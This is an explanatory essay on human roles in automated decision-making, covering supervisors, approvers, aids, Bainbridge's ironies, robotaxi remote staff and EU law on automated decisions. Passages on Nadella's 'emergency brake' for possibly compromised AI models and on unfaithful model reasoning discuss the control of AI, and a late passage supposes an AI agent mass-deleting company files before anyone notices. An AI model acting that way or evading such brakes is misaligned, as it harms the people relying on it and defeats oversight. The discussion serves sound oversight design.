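# Three roles for people in automated systems: backup supervisor, final decision-maker and user of an aid

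## The three roles and how to tell them apart

Computers now carry out part of many tasks that people once did alone, such as flying an aircraft, reading a mammogram or deciding who receives a public benefit. A person usually still takes part, in one of three main roles. A backup supervisor watches a machine that acts by itself and steps in when it fails; the machine's action stands unless the supervisor intervenes. A final decision-maker must approve any decision before it takes effect, whether or not a machine has proposed an answer. A user of an aid carries out the task with a tool that gives information, warnings, advice or drafts, and could do it without the tool.

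The choice between these forms matters because automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*). A pilot who watches an autopilot has a different job from a pilot who flies, and can fail at it in different ways.

### One office, three designs

An office that handles housing benefit claims could use any of three designs. In the automatic design, software reads each claim, pays or refuses it and sends the letter, while an officer watches the decisions and can stop any of them. In the approval design, the software reads each claim and proposes a decision, which waits until an officer accepts or changes it. In the assisted design, an officer reads each claim, works out the entitlement and writes the decision, while a tool marks missing documents.

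On an ordinary day the three officers may look much alike. Each has a claim and some machine output to look at, and each can correct a wrong refusal. Two thought experiments distinguish their roles. The first is to imagine the officer is absent and consider whether decisions still go out. The second is to imagine the officer is present but the software is off, and consider whether the work can go on.

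| Design | The person's role | Without the officer | Without the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Backup supervisor | Decisions still go out | Decisions stop until somebody works the claims by hand |
| Approval | Final decision-maker | Decisions stop and proposals pile up | The officer has no proposals to rule on and must take up the assessment too |
| Assisted | Person with an aid | Decisions stop | Work goes on, more slowly |

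If the officer is removed, only the backup supervisor's office keeps running. The effect of removing the software is a matter of degree. In the approval design, an officer who spent ten years working claims by hand can go back to it tomorrow, but a colleague who joined after the software arrived perhaps cannot. The effect can therefore change over the years even if nobody changes the software.

### A gate and a switch

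Much writing on the subject uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" in place of these roles. Both have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, and both have become vague. People use "in the loop" for both a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to define the phrases by cause and effect.

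They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this contribution constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they can prevent, modify or override those decisions. They call this contribution corrective and compare it to a switch. The officers in the approval and assisted designs are in the loop, while the officer in the automatic design is on the loop.

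A supervisor who steps in does become necessary for that one result, because the claimant would have received the refusal if the officer had not stopped it. The difference lies in all the other claims, which went out without the officer's help. Baum and Laux add that a supervisor who watches attentively and lets a correct decision pass has not been idle. That decision would have been the same without the supervisor, but nobody would have stopped a wrong one.

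An older way to describe how people and computers share work is a ten-level scale of automation, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each stage its own level. A benefits system might therefore rate high for reading documents and low for making decisions.

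Baum and Laux regard their distinction as a complement to this scale, but they point to one step whose significance the scale doesn't show. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", while at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". This is only one of the scale's nine increments, but it changes the kind of causal role the person has, from a gate that must open before the action can happen to a switch that can stop it. In the benefits office, cases would wait for the officer's approval at level 5, whereas at level 6 any case the officer had not vetoed by five o'clock would go through automatically.

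A practical way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Temporal, a company whose software keeps long-running computer processes going, publishes an example of an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and the software carries them out. As of October 2026, the example agent performs an action at once if it does not count as risky. A risky action waits for a person's answer, for days if necessary, and the program cancels it if none arrives within the time limit. The person is therefore the final decision-maker for risky actions. If the program instead went ahead when the time limit passed, the person would be a backup supervisor, even with the same screen and buttons. For actions that count as safe, the person has neither role unless they watch the actions and can stop them.

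Other writers define the phrases by risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, reserve "on the loop" for the supervision of low-risk systems and "in the loop" for medium and high risk, and add "in command" for ultimate human authority. Their example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. By the causal test, that researcher is in the loop. Defining the roles by risk also decides in advance which role a task should have, so these terms can't be used to ask whether a high-risk task might do better with a supervisor.

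### Where the test gets difficult

Suppose the approval design has run for two years and the officer now accepts every proposal without opening the file. Decisions would still stop if the officer went home, so the officer is still in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this result because decisions still require the sign-off, however routine it becomes. They observe that such a signature might satisfy the wording of European law on decisions "based solely on automated processing". But they deny that the officer oversees anything. In their sense, an overseer is systematically prepared for the job and able to monitor consciously and intervene. The removal test identifies the position a person holds, but not whether they make any use of it.

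Counting overrides doesn't settle that either. An override occurs when a person replaces the machine's answer with another, whether the machine was right or wrong. An officer who never overrides the software may have stopped reading, or the software may have made no mistakes on those claims. An officer who overrides it often may be making the results worse.

The weak point of the automatic design is time. If a letter goes out thirty seconds after the decision appears on the screen, and a file takes ten minutes to read, the officer can stop decisions in theory but not in practice. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in an autonomous car, which happens too fast for anyone to veto, so the person in the car does not supervise it in any meaningful real-time sense. That person might still adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes, which Baum and Laux count as a separate, "anticipatory"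 way of being on the loop. They also describe an "asynchronous" way, in which somebody reviews past decisions and corrects the system for the future. Neither helps a claimant whose refusal has already gone out. For that the office needs the "synchronous" kind, where a person can intervene before the decision takes effect. The intervention need not be quick. An office that held its refusals overnight so that an officer could pull some of them out would still qualify.

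One person can hold several roles in the same system. If the car asks for confirmation before every lane change but picks its own route around traffic, its occupant is a final decision-maker for lane changes and a backup supervisor for the route. The question "is there a human in the loop?" therefore has to be answered separately for each kind of decision the car makes. Similarly, a benefits office could send payments automatically while an officer monitors them, but hold refusals until that officer decides.

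Such mixtures are common, but Baum and Laux see a tension in them. A person whose action the process needs becomes part of it, and may lose the critical distance that a supervisor needs. They suggest placing another person further up to look for patterns across many decisions, or building the system to show when the operator's judgment disagrees with an independent benchmark. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In its hospital example, the radiologist who examines a head scan with a tool that highlights suspected bleeding belongs to the task layer. The senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance belong to the oversight layer.

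Some tools look like aids but fail the second half of the removal test. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality display that overlays images and tissue classifications on the field of view. The surgeon does the work, but sees boundaries and danger zones that would be invisible without the display. Baum and Laux contrast this with a judge who consults a risk score but could reach the same judgment independently. They ask whether the person could in principle form the judgment without the system, and the answer is a matter of degree. The question also matters for supervisors, because a clinician who has used an early-warning system in intensive care for years may have learned to judge which patients are in danger as the system does, and is then a less independent check on it.

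### Advice with a human final say

Most experiments on people and AI test a mixture of the approval and assisted designs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems they examined, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. Only 3 experiments divided the task between the person and the machine beforehand.

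A typical participant sees a hotel review and the machine's verdict on whether it is fake, then gives their own verdict. The participant's answer is the one that counts, so the participant is a final decision-maker. But the machine is also an aid, because the participant could judge the review without it, and the experimenters measure how well people do so. Unlike the tool that marks missing documents, the machine supplies a complete answer, which the participant can adopt without examining the review at all. The experimental set-up does not determine whether participants do the task with help or merely rule on a proposal, because that depends on how each person goes about it.

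The order of events helps determine which role a person has. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a Johns Hopkins University review of 105 articles, coded 131 sequences of interaction, some of which fit more than one pattern. In 67, the machine's answer appeared together with the problem, as in the approval design. In 28, the person answered first and then saw the machine's answer, which at least guarantees one unaided attempt. In only 16, the machine gave indirect help, such as a risk estimate for somebody deciding whether to invest, and this pattern comes closest to a pure aid. In nine, the person or the machine could delegate the decision to the other.

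Participants in these experiments are also mostly beginners with the particular system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session, no practice trials and a median of 30 task trials, and participants never learned which of their answers were right. Such results apply most directly to a newcomer who receives advice and keeps the final say. They have little bearing on a backup supervisor in the fourth hour of a shift, or on an officer who has seen thousands of proposals and learned about the bad ones through appeals.

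### Error, skill and accountability

The roles can be compared on three measures. The most familiar is error, which covers both whether people notice the machine's mistakes and whether the person and the machine together get better results.

People miss machine errors in at least two ways. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare events the longer they watch. It can occur on a long, uneventful watch even if the machine's output is not persuasive. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other evidence that should have led to a different conclusion. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. An officer who overlooks a missing payslip because the tool did not mark it commits an omission error. An officer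 who accepts a proposed refusal for lack of a payslip, although the payslip is in the file, commits a commission error. Researchers also describe automation complacency, which, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention.

A backup supervisor who notices a problem can override a single answer or take over control from the machine. Gaube and colleagues call a takeover "handover" and say it depends on the supervisor knowing enough about the situation at that moment to accept control safely.

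The joint result can be assessed by comparing the performance of the person alone (P), the machine alone (M) and the two combined (C). Augmentation means that C is greater than P. Synergy means that C is greater than both P and M. If a person scores 80 alone, a machine scores 90 alone and the two score 86 together, there is augmentation without synergy. Judged only by score, the machine would have done better by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues use these definitions in the 2024 meta-analysis, and again for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls synergy "complementarity" and uses "impairment" to mean that the machine's help makes the person's decisions worse. Baum and Laux call a person and a machine complementary when each forms a judgment separately, whether or not the result is better.

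The second measure is skill, because a design that reduces errors at first may weaken the people's ability it relies on. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period of automated or aided work. It matters in every role where the person must sometimes work without the machine or judge its answers independently.

Accountability concerns who must explain a harmful decision, put it right and bear the consequences. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. An officer is in that position if they have only thirty seconds to veto a refusal, or must sign more proposals in a day than anyone could read.

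## The case for a person as backup supervisor

Advocates of backup supervision have in mind work that a machine gets right nearly every time and where human attention is scarce. Letting the machine act by itself frees people to spend their time on the few cases that go wrong, whereas approving every action would take up most of their attention with actions that needed no approval. Few advocates would defend a system that gives an officer thirty seconds to veto a refusal.

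Engineers in process industries such as chemicals and power generation built plants on this plan decades ago, and airlines use autopilots similarly. Operators of driverless taxis and companies that deploy AI agents now make the same argument.

Part of the case for making a person the backup is that machines do routine work faster and more consistently. Bainbridge (1983), the role's best-known critic, accepted in *Ironies of Automation* that a computer can make a fully specified decision more quickly than an operator, take more dimensions into account and apply more exact criteria. Driverless-vehicle companies add that software does not get tired or drunk. In early 2026, seven of them, including the truck developer Aurora (2026) and the taxi company Waymo, answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo wrote in its letter that, over its first 127 million driverless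 miles, its rate of crashes with serious injuries or worse was 90 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas.

Supervision can also free a person to plan. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, perhaps because they no longer had to control the aircraft from moment to moment. The same pilots reported less planning under autopilot in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions.

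### One person, many machines

The argument from scale is that a supervisor's workload grows only with the number of problems, while a final decision-maker's grows with the number of decisions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, as of 17 February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. This figure is only a rough guide, because some vehicles will be parked or charging at any moment and Waymo keeps its actual staffing ratio confidential. At 400,000 rides a week, there is an average of less than two minutes of one remote worker's time per ride.

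Other figures support this. Pony.ai, a Chinese competitor, has gone from 20 vehicles per remote safety worker to 30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026). Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to 3,500 vehicles and its paid trips to more than 500,000 a week. Waymo expects staffing to change as its software improves, so dividing June's fleet by February's staff count wouldn't give a reliable ratio.

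The saving depends on the machines needing help at different times. Suppose one person covers 43 cars, each car needs help once every two hours, and each request takes half a minute. That person is busy for about eleven minutes an hour. But if all 43 cars stop at once and every passenger needs a three-minute call, the last passenger waits more than two hours.

Something like this happened in Beijing in September 2025, when hail stopped a number of Pony.ai's taxis at once. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote worker, Yu Fei, who spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers. The cars had pulled over by themselves, so the shortage of staff caused delay and discomfort. The shortage would have been far more serious if each car had needed Yu's help to stop. The average ratio of vehicles to staff is therefore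 a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what the vehicles do while they wait.

### An emergency brake for AI agents

In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that somebody with the proper authority should always be able to stop an AI model "mid-task", and compared this power to an emergency brake. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights (the numbers set during training) the way engineers could trace a fault in traditional software to a particular path through the code. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

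Nadella proposes treating an advanced model as an insider risk, much as a company treats a powerful employee. Any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, even without being malicious. Controls on what the model can access and do should therefore be outside the model.

A brake is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Nadella also asks for tamper-proof records that people can read, and for audits that do not depend on the model under review. Nadella wants the model's visible reasoning to be open to inspection, but considers this insufficient because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. These measures could help a supervisor find a problem, but they leave open who reads the records while the agent is running, and how quickly.

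### From watching to handing back

A supervisor watches an automated process, notices problems, diagnoses them, takes over, stabilises the process and hands it back. In a hypothetical plant, an automatic controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a set level by adjusting an inlet valve. An operator watches this tank and many others from a control room. Then the tank starts to leak.

When a tank leaks, an automatic controller can keep the liquid level on target by opening the valve wider. An operator watching the level would see nothing wrong, and to notice the leak would have to see that the valve is further open than usual. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

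The operator must next diagnose the cause. A wide-open valve could mean a leak, a faulty level sensor or heavier demand downstream, and each needs a different response. If the operator takes over by switching the valve to manual, the level depends on the operator's adjustments. To stabilise the process, the operator must hold the level steady or shut the tank down safely, but an operator who is out of practice may make the level swing above and below the target. Before handing control back, the operator must judge whether the controller is fit to resume. If it resumes before anyone has repaired the leak, it will hide the leak again.

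Helping with one step may not help with the others. A louder alarm helps the operator notice a problem but not identify its cause. With Nadella's brake, a person can stop a model without taking over its work, which is much easier than flying an aircraft by hand. Someone may still have to finish a half-completed task, though.

### Three degrees of attention

Some forms of driving automation demand much more attention than others. In partial automation, which the engineering body SAE International calls Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road constantly. The driver must correct mistakes even if the car gives no warning, and so is responsible for every step from watching the road to handing control back to the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for private cars is Level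 2 despite its name.

In conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to respond when the car requests a takeover. The car now detects most problems, but the driver still has to understand the situation and control the vehicle, perhaps seconds after looking up from a book.

Driverless taxis and trucks don't need anyone on board who can drive. Remote staff help when a vehicle meets something unusual, such as a blocked pick-up area, but the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without them. Aurora says that if nobody answers its truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The companies differ in who can start a request and how much the remote worker can do.

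| Company | Who can request help | What the remote worker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The car | Answer questions and suggest a path |
| Tesla | The car or a rider | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | The car | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| Motional | The car | Approve the car's plan, suggest another or direct it to a safe stop |
| Aurora | The truck | Give information or advice |

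Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training.

Only some of this is backup supervision as defined earlier. Waymo's staff do not continuously watch any car, and the car's software can reject their suggestions. So for most requests, the person is closer to an aid, and the software makes the final decision. A Tesla worker who takes direct control is a backup supervisor, but can drive the car only at about running speed.

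An on-call arrangement means people don't have to monitor the system continuously. Aurora's remote staff work twelve-hour shifts, which would be unsuitable for a job that required constant attention to a screen. The drawback is that the vehicle has to detect its own problems. If its software misreads the road and registers no difficulty, it won't request help and nobody will intervene.

Remote workers can also give a vehicle wrong information. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal safety investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Markey's office cites this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. One incident doesn't show how often such errors happen, and none of the companies would disclose how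 often remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much of the vehicles' performance depends on people.

Signal delay matters less here than it would for remote driving. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. That might be dangerous if the remote worker were braking, but in most of these systems the vehicle avoids collisions by itself. A person who answers from an outdated picture can still give bad advice, which matters more if the vehicle can't independently recognise it as bad.

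### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential argument against this role came out of the process industries. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. Managers, designers and regulators were then calling for systems without human operators, according to Strauch's tribute of the same title. Strauch reports that some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper by November 2016.

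Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which operators may get little support.

In a recent parallel, about 90 percent of Motional's remote requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After software improvements, that share fell to about 6 percent, so the staff now deal mostly with other kinds of problem. The work left for people may not resemble the work they originally trained for.

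Bainbridge argued that taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the people who must do it get less practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators are also asked to take over when something is probably wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

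Operators' knowledge also depends on practice. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching alone doesn't give them this knowledge. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of the process. Manual operators would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In that time they built up predictions and decisions they could use later, which no one can get from a glance at the instruments. A supervisor who has to act quickly, such as a driver who looks up from a book in a Level 3 car, must do so on minimal information.

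Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened, though later experiments on monitoring and takeover complicate this account. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

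Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The operator cannot check the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can at best judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is hard to see why that judgment should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

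The case for a person as backup supervisor is strongest where a bad decision is easy to recognise from its result. People can sometimes judge an outcome that they could not have produced. A supervisor may be unable to check the thousands of calculations behind a car's route, for example, but still see that the car is driving into floodwater. A supervisor is much less likely to notice a mistake that looks like a reasonable answer, as a wrongly refused benefit claim might.

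The job can also be miserable, since it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there.

### Alarms, shutdowns and practice

Bainbridge did not conclude that plants should go back to manual control, but recommended automatic alarms, and even alarms on the alarms, for rare events that need a quick response. Large plants also need a way to analyse the alarms, because many flashing red lights confuse people. Displays can show target values beside actual ones, though an operator who expects no failure may not look.

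Automatic systems should also "fail obviously". People's performance often declines gradually under strain, which is usually considered a strength, but a gradual decline in a machine makes failure harder to detect. The controller on the leaking tank could signal that its valve had moved unusually far, even while the level stayed normal. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

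Bainbridge would have the system shut itself down where shutdown is simple and low-cost. A person can shut it down if the process can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because a person or a machine must stabilise it. For failures that leave less time, heavily practised responses can "buy time". If more actions are needed than a person can perform, the machine should take some of them.

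Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge says nobody should build the plant if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

To preserve their skill, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. Operating procedures can't cover such faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The most successful systems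 may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Scale can help backup supervisors keep their skills. The owner of a car that needs help once a month would get very little practice. A remote worker who covers dozens of cars, and takes requests from a whole fleet, may handle similar problems every day. This keeps the worker in practice for common requests, though probably not for a collision or a citywide failure. Maintaining skill is therefore part of the argument from scale, and its advocates could mention it more often than they do.

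### When supervision can work

Much depends on a comparison of times. The supervisor needs to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before harm

A driver in a partly automated car may have only a second or two to respond. If a driverless taxi can stop safely by itself, a remote worker can take a minute to deal with a blocked street without putting anyone in greater danger. The taxi still needs a suitable place to stop, because a car halted across a fire station's exit could delay fire engines.

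A supervisor who can respond quickly also needs the information, skill and authority to act. Someone who covers several machines needs spare capacity in case many fail at once. The role therefore works best where failures are visible, the machine can make itself safe while it waits, and the people who step in have recently dealt with something similar.

AI agents meet some of these conditions better than others. Stopping an agent that is drafting a long report does little harm, and a supervisor can read the draft before restarting it. But an agent with access to a company's files could delete thousands of them before anyone read its log. Under Bainbridge's rule for very fast failures, the company would then have to block mass deletion automatically or withhold that power from the agent.

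## The case for a person as final decision-maker

A supervisor who waits for visible trouble will seldom catch a wrongly refused benefit claim. Advocates of a human final decision-maker want a person to decide such claims before any refusal takes effect. They accept that this is slow, and most would reserve it for decisions that can seriously harm somebody.

The main arguments for giving a person the final decision concern missing facts, values, the right to a hearing and accountability. Only the argument from missing facts requires the person to be more accurate than the machine in at least some cases, so it gets weaker as machines improve.

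### Facts the machine never received

A machine uses only recorded information, so it can miss relevant facts that a person knows. Suppose the benefits software proposes to refuse a claim because the claimant missed a deadline, but the officer knows from a phone call that the claimant was in hospital that week. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula may predict quite well who will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who learns that one of those people has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Such facts are too rare for software to learn from, but a person immediately understands what they mean.

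This argument requires the officer to beat the software only on the cases where the officer changes its answer, not on average. But the officer still has to know which answers to change. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians find too many exceptions when they are free to depart from a formula. Whether overrides help on balance therefore has to be measured.

The argument also depends on how much the machine can read. Software that processes only the boxes on a form would miss the hospital stay, but a language model that reads the claimant's letters and the notes of the phone call could pick it up. The officer would then have an advantage only in what nobody wrote down, such as impressions from an interview, some of which are valuable and some of which are prejudice.

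### Decisions that weigh values

The judge in Baum and Laux's example, who consults a score for a prisoner's risk of reoffending, must still decide whether to grant parole, which is a different question. Let p be the chance that the prisoner commits a serious offence if released, H the harm of that offence and D the harm of keeping the prisoner locked up. If detention would prevent the offence, release does less expected harm when

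p × H < D, or equally when p < D/H.

A judge who considers the offence four times as bad as the detention should release anyone whose risk is below 25 percent, while one who considers it twice as bad should release anyone below 50 percent. The first judge would keep a prisoner with a 35 percent risk in prison and the second would release the same prisoner, even though they agree about the prediction. Better data would improve the estimate of p but wouldn't determine the ratio of D to H.

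The judge therefore doesn't need to predict better than the machine. But the argument doesn't show that a person must decide every case. A parliament could set the ratio once and let software apply it to everybody, which would at least treat similar prisoners alike. The people who set the ratio would then have what Baum and Laux call an anticipatory role.

Advocates reply that nobody can write down all the relevant values beforehand. A prisoner's mother may be dying, or following a rule to the letter may defeat its purpose, and somebody then has to decide what matters most. This argument is good for unusual cases but weak for routine claims.

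### Reasons and a hearing

Many legal systems give people who face an adverse decision a right to know the reasons and to answer them. One defence of this right is that hearings bring out missing facts. Its strongest defenders base it on the principle that someone about to lose a home or a job should be able to put their case to a person who can understand it and change the decision. On this view, even a correct decision wrongs the claimant if nobody listened. Some opponents of autonomous weapons similarly object that even when a machine strikes a lawful target, it takes a life without any human having judged that this person should die.

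*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a dispute between Uber and four drivers whose accounts it deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had given the drivers a hearing, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Both would be failings even if every driver had committed fraud.

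A hearing can also come after the decision. An office could refuse claims automatically and promise each claimant a prompt appeal to an officer. That would cost much less than giving everyone a hearing, but it would favour people with the time and confidence to appeal, and some claimants would miss rent payments while they waited.

### Somebody to answer for the decision

When an officer signs a refusal, the claimant and any later tribunal know whom to question. Nobody can discipline or dismiss software. Advocates often add that an officer who expects questions will take more care. That prediction could be false, but the basic demand for an answerable person doesn't depend on it.

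The demand for a person to make the final decision depends on that person having power, because an officer's signature has little moral value if the officer could not have decided otherwise. If a manager sets a target that leaves no time to read the files, for example, the officer's name on the letter directs attention to the wrong person. Legal liability raises further problems.

### Which decisions are sensitive

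Most advocates don't want a person to approve every action a computer takes, so they need a way to identify the decisions that matter. There are four common tests.

| Test | Example of a decision kept for a person | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Ending somebody's employment | Many small automated deductions can add up to a severe loss |
| Reversibility | Deleting the only copy of a record | A tenant may lose a home before winning an appeal |
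| Legal right | Refusing a benefit that the law grants | An earlier step, such as a score, may already have settled the matter |
| Direction | Refusing a claim, while software may approve one | Approval can do harm too, as with a loan the borrower can't repay |

The directional test saves the most work. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week, the software would approve 800, and an officer needs ten minutes for each file. Officers would need about 167 hours a week to decide every claim. Under the directional test, the software may approve claims but only an officer may refuse them. Officers would then decide the remaining 200 claims in about 33 hours, roughly one full-time job.

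The test assumes that wrong refusals are worse than wrong approvals. This is plausible in the benefits office, because a wrong refusal may leave a claimant hungry while a wrong approval loses the office only money, though the claimant can also suffer if the office later demands the money back. In parole decisions, a wrong refusal harms the prisoner and much of the risk of a wrong approval falls on the public, so anyone who applies a directional test there must first decide whose harm counts for more.

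### Review and reservation

A final decision-maker can review a machine's proposal or make the whole decision. Under review, as in the approval design, the officer opens a claim and sees that the software proposes a refusal. Under reservation, the software gives no answer in sensitive cases and the officer decides from the file, though a tool may still sort the documents.

Reviewing the machine's proposals takes the officer less work than deciding alone, and a good proposal can draw attention to something the officer would have missed. But the officer sees an answer before forming one, and may approve it without much scrutiny. Reserving the highest-stakes decisions for the officer protects the officer's independence and gives regular practice. It also means deciding those cases without the machine's judgment, which is a loss if the machine's judgment is better.

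A directional rule makes reservation harder. If the software pays every claim it would approve, officers know that it would not have paid any of the claims they receive, even if its recommendation is hidden. The office could mix in 50 unmarked claims a week that the software would have approved. Reviewing them would take about eight more hours a week, and would also show how often officers refuse claims the software would approve.

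### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. It therefore combines the tests of legal right and severity.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person affected, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 22, a human therefore decides by default, but in the excepted cases a human may become involved only when somebody asks.

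The interpretation of "solely" matters because, read literally, the word might not cover a decision that a person signed without reading. European data protection authorities took a stricter view in their 2018 guidelines, under which a token gesture is not enough and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The court in the Uber case applied much the same standard.

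The Court of Justice of the EU went further in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

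The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

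A loan officer who must sign each refusal is in the loop by the removal test. After *SCHUFA*, though, that signature doesn't necessarily keep the score outside Article 22, because it also matters how much the officer relies on the score. An organisation can't control that reliance just by adding an approval button.

Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the present article as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects that the proposal would abandon that structure. At present, an organisation that claims an automated decision is necessary for a contract may have to explain why an equally effective human alternative would not do. Turki writes that under the proposal, the existence of such an alternative would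 no longer by itself show that automation was unnecessary. Researchers for the European Trade Union Institute applied the new wording to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's position.

The proposal has met resistance among EU governments. A draft compromise in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, and the two bodies must agree on a text before the law changes.

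### Article 14 of the AI Act

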